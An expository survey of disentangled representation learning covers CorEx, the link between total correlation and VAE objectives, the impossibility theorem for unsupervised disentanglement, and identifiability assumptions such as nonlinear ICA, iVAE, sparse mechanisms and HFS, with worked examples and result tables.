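InfoGAN rewards any information about the code, whether or not it reflects structure in the data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, instead look for latent variables that account for the dependence among the observed ones. Their principle, total correlation explanation or CorEx, maximises

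TC(x) − TC(x|z),

where TC(x|z) is the total correlation that remains among the observed variables once z is known. If z is their only common cause, they are independent given z and the second term is zero.

For example, suppose a hidden trait z is a fair bit, and three survey answers each match it with probability 0.9, independently of one another. Each answer has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is 2.269 bits, so TC(x) is 0.731 bits. The answers are independent given z, so z explains all 0.731 bits. A copy of the first answer would explain only 0.640 bits, because the other two answers still share 0.091 bits when the first is known.

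The trait is hidden, so CorEx learns a rule for inferring z from the answers. The best rule here gives z = 1 a probability of 0.999 if all three answers are 1, and 0.9 if two are. With many observed variables, the original algorithm sorts them into groups with one latent variable each. It alternates between updating the rules and moving each observed variable towards the latent variable most informative about it. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of observed variables.

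Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied CorEx to a personality survey in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements. It sorted the statements into five groups, which exactly matched the five traits the survey's designers intended to measure. None of the other methods they tried recovered these groups, even when set to find five. Independent component analysis, which assumes the underlying signals are independent, came closest. Ver Steeg and Galstyan explain that traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated, which violates this assumption but not that of CorEx. The result does not show whether CorEx measured each person's traits accurately.

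*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) reports further uses in brain imaging, text and finance, and claims that individual CorEx factors often match true factors of variation.

### From CorEx to the VAE objective

A latent vector that simply copies all the observed variables also explains all their dependence. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, therefore subtract the total correlation of the latent variables:

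TC(x) − TC(x|z) − TC(z).

In the survey example, copying the three answers now scores 0.731 − 0 − 0.731 = 0, while the single hidden trait still scores 0.731 bits.

The difference TC(x) − TC(x|z) equals Σ_i I(x_i;z) − I(x;z). With independent encoder noise, I(x;z) + TC(z) is again the sum of the separate I(z_j;x), so the objective becomes

Σ_i I(x_i;z) − Σ_j I(z_j;x).

Gao and colleagues replace the first sum with a variational lower bound, using a decoder q(x_i|z) for each observed variable, and the second with an upper bound, using a prior r(z_j) for each latent variable. The result is

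Σ_i H(x_i) + E[log q(x|z)] − E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

The entropies H(x_i) do not depend on the model. If r is a standard normal distribution for each latent variable and the decoder treats the pixels as independent given z, the other two terms are the plain VAE objective.

A plain VAE therefore already maximises a lower bound on an objective that penalises total correlation, TC(z), although it often mixes the factors. One possible reason is that the bound is loose. The objective also does not single out the true factors, since the codes of generators A and B score the same. Adding extra weight to TC(z) gives the FactorVAE objective.

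Gao and colleagues also use the link to put more information into chosen latent variables. Their AnchorVAE lowers the weight of the divergence term for those variables, whereas β-VAE raises it for all latent variables. On CelebA, they halved the weight for 5 of 2,048 latent variables. These five then had the highest mutual information with the image, about 3.5 each, and controlled skin colour, head angle, smiling, hair and lighting. In a plain VAE, the two most informative latent variables had mutual information of 3.1 and 2.8, but one mixed skin colour with hair and the other mixed emotion with head angle. Gao and colleagues judged the separation by eye and did not compute a disentanglement score.

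## Why independence alone does not recover the factors

In the InfoGAN example, generators A and B both had independent codes, but only A's matched shape and size. The same problem arises in VAEs that penalise total correlation, because latent variables can be perfectly independent and still mix all the factors.

### Rotating two independent factors

Let v₁ and v₂ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

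z₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2

z₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/√2.

Like v₁ and v₂, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal, and their covariance is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation of z₁ and z₂ is zero, as it is for v₁ and v₂. The rotation also loses no information. A decoder can undo it, for example by computing v₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and reconstruct the image as well as it could from v₁ and v₂.

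After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable has a correlation of 0.707 with each factor, so their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 bits. The gap between the best and second-best latent variables is therefore zero for both factors, which makes MIG zero. A 30-degree rotation would give 1 bit for the better match and 0.21 bits for the other. Total correlation is zero at every angle, so penalising it cannot favour the correct angle.

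The example works because the joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation does not change it. Other distributions do not have this symmetry. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are independent fair coins with values −1 and 1. If z₁ is not zero, the coins agree and z₂ must be zero, so the rotated variables are dependent, with a total correlation of 1 bit. A penalty on total correlation would then rule out the rotation.

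Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent signals in mixed data, relies on this difference. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that independence is enough to recover the signals, up to their order and scale, if the mixing is linear and at most one signal is normally distributed. A model is called identifiable when the data and the model's assumptions determine its latent variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews Comon's result and the attempts to extend it to nonlinear mixing.

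### Nonlinear mixing

Images depend on their factors in a nonlinear way. Moving an object by ten pixels, for example, does not add a fixed pattern to the picture. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, non-normal factors no longer help. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case and showed how to construct families of them. They stress that the solutions differ in more than the order and scale of the recovered factors.

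Any two observed variables x₁ and x₂ can be turned into an independent pair by keeping x₁ and replacing x₂ with its percentile among the cases that have the same x₁. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. For example, x₁ and x₂ could be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. If x₁ is 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so an x₂ of 1.4 is at the 84th percentile. Together, x₁ and this percentile contain all the information in the two pixels. If independence were the only criterion, the brightness of any single pixel would therefore count as a true factor.

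### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues applied this argument to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first released in 2018 and published at a conference in 2019. Their theorem assumes at least two factors, which are continuous and independent. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

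- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Changing any one factor changes every component of f(z), almost everywhere.

The proof constructs such functions in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes the factors independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries.
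4. Reverse steps 2 and 1.

Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.84 and 0.5. Step 2 turns them into about 1 and 0, a rotation by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, and reversing step 2 gives 0.76 and 0.24. If the first factor changes to 0.5 and the second stays the same, the new variables both become 0.5. Changing one factor has changed both new variables, even though they are independent and uniform like the original factors. Infinitely many rotations have this effect, so there are infinitely many such functions.

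For any model that generates images from z, a second model can start from f(z), recover z, and generate the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two models. If the representation it learns is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z), and vice versa.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not surprise readers familiar with nonlinear ICA. They consider its main novelty to be the explicit construction of completely entangled latent variables. The theorem covers only independent factors with a continuous distribution, though they expect a similar result for dependent factors. The discrete case is simpler when every combination of factor values is equally likely, as in dSprites. Reassigning its 737,280 combinations to the images in any order leaves the factors independent.

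The theorem treats all generative models alike, so it does not show that a particular method must fail on a particular dataset. A neural network learns some functions much more easily than others, a tendency called an inductive bias, and the functions that recover the factors people care about may be among the easy ones. According to Locatello and colleagues, success requires both a bias in the model, so that training selects a specific solution, and suitable structure in the data, so that this solution matches the true factors.

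### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering every combination of the following:

- **Six methods:** β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information that the latent variables may carry.
- **Six penalty strengths** for each method.
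- **Seven datasets:** dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, 3D Shapes, and three variants of dSprites with coloured shapes, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.
- **Fifty random seeds**, which determine the initial weights and other chance elements of training.

All the models had ten latent variables and used the same convolutional network, optimiser and batch size. The researchers fixed the settings in advance and computed six disentanglement scores for each model.

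On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. On Cars3D, the ranges of FactorVAE scores for the six methods overlapped heavily, and a run with a poor penalty strength but a good seed often beat one with a good strength but a bad seed. No method was consistently best across datasets and scores. The researchers point out that a method might have done better with strengths outside the six tested.

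Chance may therefore help explain why Kim and Mnih disagreed with Chen, Li and colleagues about whether FactorVAE beats β-VAE on dSprites. A difference between two methods means little unless each is run with many random seeds, and even then it may not hold on another dataset.

### Independent samples and dependent means

The penalties reduced the dependence they targeted. Locatello and colleagues found that as the penalty grew, the total correlation of samples drawn from the encoder generally fell, but the total correlation of the encoder's means, which people usually use as the representation, generally rose. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it penalises the covariance of the means. The researchers estimated total correlation by fitting a normal distribution, which captures only linear dependence, but the average mutual information between pairs of latent variables followed largely the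 same pattern.

Noise can produce this difference. Suppose two means each have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8. The samples then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.16. Their total correlation is 0.013 nats, while that of the means is 0.51 nats. A penalty on the samples would treat these latent variables as almost independent, although the means, which a person would use as the representation, are strongly dependent.

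### Choosing a model without labels

If results vary this much between runs, a user needs a way to identify the good ones. Disentanglement scores cannot do this in a truly unsupervised setting because computing them requires the true factors, and someone who had those labels could use them in training instead. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing runs without labels for the target dataset.

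They first looked for a general rule, such as a penalty strength that works well everywhere, and found none. They then checked whether the scores correlated with quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, the lower bound on the log-probability, and the total correlation. Some did, but the correlations followed no clear pattern across datasets.

Finally, they chose the method and penalty strength that scored best on one dataset and applied them to another. The table shows how often a model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen one across 10,000 trials. They always compared the two models on a new random seed.

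| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings that work well on one dataset therefore lose most of their benefit on a new one. They transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured variant, which are nearly the same data. Even with perfect settings, results would still vary between seeds, and a user without labels could not tell a good run from a bad one.

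### Whether higher scores help later tasks

One argument for disentangled representations is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation. On dSprites and its variants, every disentanglement score except Modularity correlated with the classifiers' accuracy. The correlation was weaker on 3D Shapes and weak or absent on the other datasets. Something other than disentanglement may explain the correlation, since some of the scores also increase when a representation contains more information about the factors.

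One study tested whether classifiers need fewer training examples when representations are more disentangled. It measured efficiency as accuracy after 100 training examples divided by accuracy after 10,000, so a classifier that reached 40% with the small set and 80% with the large one would have an efficiency of 0.5. Representations with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

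This is limited evidence against a general benefit. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the study provides little evidence about representations that are. It also did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the 2020 journal version, extends the study to over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores, and reaches the same conclusions about seeds, model selection and later tasks.

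### How VAEs line up with the factors by accident

β-VAEs often learn separate latent variables for position and size, which is surprising if independence does not determine the rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to a simplification in the encoder.

They first prove that rotating the latent space does not change the best value of the ideal VAE objective. The usual prior is rotationally symmetric, and the decoder can undo any rotation of the encoder's output. In practice, however, encoders add independent noise to each latent variable because this makes the divergence easy to calculate. If the noise levels differ, rotating the noise makes it correlated, which the encoder cannot reproduce, so some rotations give a worse objective value than others.

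Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the cost with a decoder that turns two latent variables, x and y, into three pixels:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise of variance a in x adds (4² + 3² + 5²)a = 50a to the expected squared error in the pixels, while noise of variance b in y adds only 3b. Less noise means a higher divergence, and for a fixed divergence the product ab is fixed. If ab = 1, the error 50a + 3b is lowest with little noise in x and more in y, and the minimum is 2√150, or about 24.5.

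After a rotation by 45 degrees, both latent variables have a large effect on the pixels, and the error becomes 30.5a + 22.5b. Its minimum is 52.4, more than twice the original decoder's, because noise in either variable now adds a lot to the error. The original decoder is not quite optimal, since rotating it by about 5 degrees lowers the error to 23.2, the lowest possible value. At that rotation, the two latent variables change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

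This preference resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version for nonlinear decoders, in which, around each image, the noise favours latent variables that change the image in directions at right angles to one another. The proof assumes that each latent variable either has little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. For more than 90% of training in their experiments, the divergence stayed within 3% of the value this assumption implies.

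They also tested the explanation by letting the encoder produce correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. The table shows average disentanglement scores, measured with a version of MIG adapted to continuous factors.

| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE with correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

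On dSprites, changing only the β-VAE's independent noise removed most of its advantage over a plain autoencoder, which has no divergence term and no noise. This is strong evidence that independent noise causes the alignment. But the unchanged β-VAE scored 0.33, which is far from perfect, so the alignment matches the true factors only in part.

However, if two factors in a linear model change the image by equal amounts and in directions at right angles, every rotation has the same loss. The noise favors the right rotation only if the factors differ in how much they change the image.

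### Hiding the convenient structure

The accidental alignment helps only if the directions that the VAE prefers are also the true factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argue that the standard datasets happen to satisfy this condition. To test their claim, they changed the images slightly without changing the factors:

1. They trained several β-VAEs and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled one.
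2. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They applied the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it.

The pattern for each image depends only on its true factors, which remain independent. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum strength. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds. SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also use information about how the factors change over time, and PCL is not a VAE.

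| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The results on 3D Shapes are convincing. The alteration lowered the score of every VAE by more than half, while random noise lowered none of them. PCL scored about the same on the altered images, so the factors were still recoverable. The total correlation penalties in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE did not prevent the drop, which suggests that much of their success also comes from the alignment.

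The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Random noise hurt FactorVAE more than the targeted pattern did, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. Zietlow and colleagues note that dSprites images differ little from each other, so noise can hide the less prominent factors, such as rotation.

Stronger penalties recovered some of the lost disentanglement, but only once the models had begun to leave out factors. The patterns were also designed to mislead a VAE, so the experiment does not show how often natural images would mislead one. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the benchmarks.

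### When the true factors are correlated

So far, the true factors were independent, and the problem was that other variables were independent too. If the true factors are correlated, a penalty on dependence discourages the model from recovering them. If two normal factors have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, a code that copies them receives a total correlation penalty of 3.1 nats under β-TCVAE with β = 6. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a code that uses those instead receives no penalty.

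In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated. A model trained on photographs of people may learn one latent variable for overall size and another for how large the feet are relative to the body. But a person can easily imagine foot length changing while height stays the same, and a disentangled representation should allow one to change without the other.

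The VAE objective has the same bias even without an added penalty. A disentangled model with an independent prior would sample height and foot size independently, so it would generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they appear in the data. It would therefore fit the data worse than an entangled model. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the prior is independent and the true factors are not, a model can match the distribution of the data only if its latent variables are entangled. The proof assumes that a smooth invertible function can turn the true factors into variables with the prior's distribution. This is a stronger obstacle than the impossibility theorem, because many entangled models fit the data better than the disentangled one when the factors are correlated, but only equally well when the factors are independent.

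To see what happens in practice, they used the same six methods to train 2,880 models without supervision on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm images. Each version had one pair of correlated factors. They then measured how hard it was to separate two factors in the latent variables, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical other pair, strong correlation |
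|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Entanglement increased with the correlation on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on 3D Shapes. Models trained on strongly correlated data from that dataset typically had one latent variable for the common trend in size and angle and another for deviations from it, similar to the sum and difference in the example. The methods could still separate weakly correlated factors.

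Träuble and colleagues also found that scores computed over all the factors can miss a single entangled pair. Chen, Li and colleagues used one such score, MIG, to judge β-TCVAE with dependent viewing angles, so the success they reported may be overstated.

This mixing matters when one factor is sensitive, such as a person's sex. If a latent variable combines sex with another factor, a prediction of that other factor can also depend on sex. Träuble and colleagues measured this unfairness and found that it rose with the correlation between the factors.

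The entangled models still encoded both factors, but not along separate latent axes. A model trained on strongly correlated data could reconstruct large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with that size in training. Its latent variables for these new images extended the pattern of the training data in a regular way. A linear correction fitted to only 100 labelled images also lowered the entanglement on 3D Shapes from 0.38 to 0.17.

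### Later explanations and replies

Some researchers select models by how closely their codes match those of other trained models. ModelCentrality does this for InfoGAN-CR, and Duan and colleagues proposed a similar method for VAEs in 2020. Good models are likely to learn matching codes if training systematically favours the true factors, as it does on the usual benchmarks because of the accidental alignment. On data like the altered 3D Shapes images, however, the same bias favours an entangled code, so the models' codes could match and still be entangled.

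Other work looks for further biases that could explain why VAEs succeed. Chen, Xiang and Wang argue from their results with β-STCVAE that the independent prior is a bias, because it favours simple features. They also cite evidence that gradient descent converges faster on disentangled models. Both biases are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because they help only when the factors of interest are the ones that are simple or fast to learn.

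*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the factors are identifiable without labels if each one changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others, even if the factors are statistically dependent. Earlier proofs of this kind required independent factors and covered narrower families of functions. Rolínek and colleagues found that VAEs favour a similar property by accident, but here it is an assumption about how the data are generated. The result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which rules out recovery only when the process that generates the data is unrestricted. It is hard to check whether the restriction holds for real images, because that requires knowing how each true factor changes the image.

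## Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Recovering the true factors requires an assumption beyond independence, for example about how the factors are distributed or how they change over time. Some of these assumptions come with a proof of identifiability, while others have only benchmark results to support them.

### Linear mixtures of non-normal signals

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals, called sources, from mixtures of them. It assumes that the data have the form x = As, where s is the list of sources and A is an unknown matrix that mixes them. For example, each microphone in a room records a different weighted sum of the same voices.

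Principal component analysis turns the recordings into uncorrelated signals with equal variance, after which only a rotation is unknown. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) uses the Darmois-Skitovich theorem to explain why independence can determine that rotation. By this theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that contributes to both is normal. A wrong rotation makes at least two sources contribute to the same pair of outputs, so those outputs must be dependent if at most one source is normal.

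Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. It is zero for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. If two independent uniform sources have equal variance, rotating them by an angle θ gives outputs with an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so mixing brings the outputs closer to normal. An algorithm can therefore recover the sources by choosing the rotation that makes the outputs as far from normal as possible. This fails for two normal sources, because the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle.

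Comon's theorem guarantees that minimising the total correlation of the outputs, a measure of their dependence, recovers the sources. Their order and scale remain unknown. The scale is unknown because, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing its column of A by the same constant doesn't change the data.

Normal sources can also be separable if their distributions change over time. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) lists this as a further route to identifiability, along with sources being correlated with their own past. Both properties also help when the mixing is nonlinear.

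### Time segments and class labels

Time-contrastive learning, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each sample came from. The method assumes that the sources are independent within a segment and that their distributions, for example their variances, differ between segments. The network then learns features that are linear mixtures of simple functions of the sources, such as their squares. Linear ICA can recover these functions if they are independent over the whole recording. Training the classifier raises a variational lower bound on the mutual information between the features and the segment number.

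Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to VAEs in 2020 with the identifiable VAE (iVAE). It replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u), where u is an observed variable such as time or a class label. The latent variables must be independent given u but may be dependent over the whole dataset, so the relevant dependence measure is total correlation given u.

Suppose two normal factors each have variance 1 in class A, while in class B their variances are 4 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent in class A. In class B, the rotated variables have a correlation of −0.6 and their mutual information is 0.22 nats, so requiring independence within both classes rules out the rotation. If the classes differed only in their means, the rotated variables would be independent in both classes, and the labels would not help rule it out.

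The proof for nonlinear mixing needs more classes. If both the means and variances of ten factors vary, it needs at least 21 values of u that change the factors in sufficiently different ways. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* that proofs of this kind typically exclude normally distributed factors with constant variance.

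### Pairs that differ in few factors

Another source of information is pairs of images in which only some factors have changed, such as two nearby frames of a video. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, knowing how many factors changed in each pair is enough to recover the factors, even without knowing which ones changed.

The proof relies on comparing different pairs. If size and colour change in one pair, and size and position change in another, size is the only factor that changes in both. For every factor, there must be some chance of drawing two pairs in which only that factor changes in both. This condition fails if size and colour always change together, because no comparison could then separate them.

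In practice, their algorithm does not need the number of changed factors. For each latent variable, it computes the KL divergence between the two images' encodings. If the divergence is small, it treats the variable as unchanged and uses the average of the two encodings for both images. The VAE still has its usual prior, but the image pairs make the factors identifiable, so a total correlation penalty is unnecessary.

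Locatello and colleagues found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably on several benchmarks. Träuble and colleagues found that the pairs also helped separate correlated factors, which unsupervised VAEs tended to mix.

However, an identifiability proof does not ensure that training finds the right solution. SlowVAE, which assumes that most factors barely change between frames, also has such a proof, but its score and those of the other VAEs fell sharply on the altered 3D Shapes images of Zietlow and colleagues.

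### Sparse mechanisms

Lachapelle and colleagues assume that each action, or each factor's past, affects only a few factors. In their introductory example, a video shows a tree, a robot and a ball, and the model also receives a record of the robot's actions. The model learns the latent variables together with a graph whose arrows show what affects each variable, and training limits the number of arrows.

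Suppose an action changes only an object's size. If the latent variables are 45-degree mixtures of size and position, the action changes both of them, so the graph needs two arrows instead of one. A sparsity constraint, which limits the number of arrows, therefore favours the unmixed code. The model still assumes that the latent variables are independent given the past and the actions, but the sparsity constraint determines the rotation.

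Lachapelle and colleagues prove which factors the graph can separate. When the model uses actions, two factors can be separated if each responds to some action that does not affect the other. No action needs to affect only one factor. For example, size, colour and position are all recoverable if one action changes size and colour, a second changes colour and position, and a third changes size and position. Two factors that respond to exactly the same actions may stay mixed, a result called partial disentanglement.

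The proofs also require that factors do not affect each other within the same time step and that the effects vary enough (sufficient influence). A small version of one of their examples shows how recovery can fail without sufficient influence. Let each of two factors equal 0.5 times its own last value plus 0.3 times the other's, with equal normal noise, and let an action shift only the first. The true graph has four arrows between time steps and one from the action. The sum and difference of the factors evolve separately, so their graph has only two arrows between time steps and two from the action. Both graphs fit the data equally well, but the one with fewer arrows mixes the factors.

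To test the method, they trained a VAE that learns a probability for each arrow using the same Gumbel-softmax relaxation as L2X. The table gives results for a synthetic dataset with ten factors whose means and variances depend on actions. It shows the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R, which measures how well a linear combination of all the latent variables predicts each factor.

| Method | MCC | R |
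|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| iVAE | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Lachapelle and colleagues, no limit on arrows | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Lachapelle and colleagues, limited arrows | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Supervised encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 |

β-TCVAE retained nearly all the information about the factors but did not separate them, as one would expect if a total correlation penalty cannot choose the rotation. iVAE did little better, although it also received the actions.

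The advantage depends on the assumptions. In random graphs with 40% of the possible arrows from actions, limiting the arrows raised MCC from 0.67 to 0.94, but with 90% it lowered MCC slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. On time-series data that violated sufficient influence, limiting the arrows did not improve the results, and SlowVAE and PCL scored higher.

In these tests, the researchers set the limit to the true number of arrows, which a user would not know. When they instead chose the limit by how closely repeated runs agreed, they got a reasonable value, but not always the best one. The observations also came from random neural networks, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on images.

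### Restricting the values a code can take

Latent quantisation, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, restricts each latent variable to a small set of learned values. The method also uses strong weight decay, which pushes the network's weights towards zero.

Suppose two factors each have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each latent variable can take four values. The sum of the factors has seven possible values, too many for one latent variable. But one latent variable can store the first factor, and the other can store the remainder when the sum is divided by 4. These two latent variables are independent if all 16 combinations of the factors are equally likely. Quantisation therefore rules out a simple rotation but not every mixture. Hsu and colleagues rely on weight decay to favour decoders that give each latent value a consistent meaning. They have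 no proof that this recovers the factors, but in their benchmarks the method beat earlier ones on modularity and explicitness.

Tripod (Hsu et al., 2024) adds two penalties to quantisation, one on total correlation and one that discourages a latent variable from changing how the others affect the image. Combining existing versions of the three techniques brought little benefit, so Hsu and colleagues modified each one. The resulting model had the best results on four image benchmarks, and removing any of the three parts made it worse. Penalising total correlation thus helps as one of several constraints, but the evidence again comes from benchmarks.

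Hausdorff factorised support (HFS), which Roth and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed for correlated factors. It assumes only that every combination of the latent variables' values can occur, not that the variables are independent. For example, tall people tend to have longer feet, but if every height can occur with every foot length, the range of possible foot lengths is the same at every height.

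The HFS penalty forms new combinations of the latent values in a batch, measures the distance from each to the nearest real latent vector, and takes the largest. Suppose two factors each take the values 0 and 1 and agree 90% of the time. A total correlation penalty would discourage the true code, but all four combinations occur, so the HFS penalty is zero. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, some combinations of the new values never occur, and the largest distance is 0.71.

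HFS requires the factors' ranges to have clear limits. Two jointly normal factors can take any pair of values, before or after a rotation, so their ranges do not identify the correct rotation. A small batch may also lack rare combinations, which would make the penalty positive even for the true code. Roth and colleagues report relative improvements of over 60% on earlier methods in some settings, but *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) lists HFS among the methods that lack guarantees.

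### Correlations hidden within a label

Hu and Chen study a supervised problem in which the training data are labeled with two attributes, such as a person's activity and identity. If the attributes are correlated, one can require their representations to be independent given the activity label. But the label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one person may stroll more than another. Forcing independence among all the walking samples can remove the difference between strolling and brisk walking, even though that difference helps distinguish walking from running.

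The CoDID method looks for such subtypes by clustering the representations, and minimises conditional mutual information within each cluster. Clustering errors can make the problem worse. For example, if a cluster contains two subtypes in equal numbers, and 75% of the first come from person A and 75% of the second from person B, then subtype and person share 0.189 bits. If one representation fully preserved subtype and the other fully preserved person, the two would share at least that much, so reducing their shared information to zero must destroy some information about subtype or person. CoDID therefore learns weights for the shuffled pairs in its estimate of conditional mutual information. In this example, the ideal weights are 1.5 for the common combinations and 0.5 for the rare ones.

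The table shows accuracy in predicting the first attribute. In the coloured-digit training data, colour correlates with whether the digit is odd or even, and this correlation is reversed in the test data. The activity data come from phone sensors, and the test set contains only people who are not in the training data.

| Method | Coloured digits | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no penalty | 79.2% | 71.2% |
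| Independent representations | 56.9% | 74.9% |
| Independent given the attribute label | 58.5% | 71.4% |
| HFS | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| CoDID | 85.2% | 86.2% |

Three of the penalties reduced accuracy on the digits by at least 12 percentage points, so penalising the wrong kind of dependence can be worse than no penalty. Across seven datasets, CoDID beat the best alternative by an average of 7.8 points. Hu and Chen prove that conditioning on the wrong groups loses information, but they don't prove that CoDID recovers the right ones. Prediction accuracy when correlations change is only indirect evidence of disentanglement.

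### Total correlation in two methods from 2026

In *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a network to separate nonlinear mixtures by minimising the total correlation of its outputs. They estimate this correlation from the eigenvalues of kernel matrices, so the method needs neither a discriminator nor a variational bound. A final layer makes the outputs uncorrelated with equal variance.

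Li and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable without further constraints, and they do not prove that their network supplies one. In 90 trials with noisy mixtures of three simple patterns, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true sources, compared with 0.84 for the best of 11 linear algorithms. On a satellite-style image with five known materials, its error was no higher than that of two linear methods for four of the materials. They compare the network with iVAE and two other nonlinear methods only through pictures, which they describe as showing similar performance.

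In a harder test, they mixed three patterns linearly and then applied the same increasing curve to each mixed signal. This is a much narrower problem than general nonlinear mixing, because one can undo the curve on each signal separately and then apply linear ICA. The network still separated the patterns only partly, with some details distorted or missing. The results therefore do not show that low total correlation is enough to separate nonlinear mixtures in general.

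Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, use total correlation to recover the arrangement of data that an unknown linear operation has scrambled, such as images that all had their pixels shuffled in the same way. They assume that the original signal has similar statistics at every position and that nearby points are correlated.

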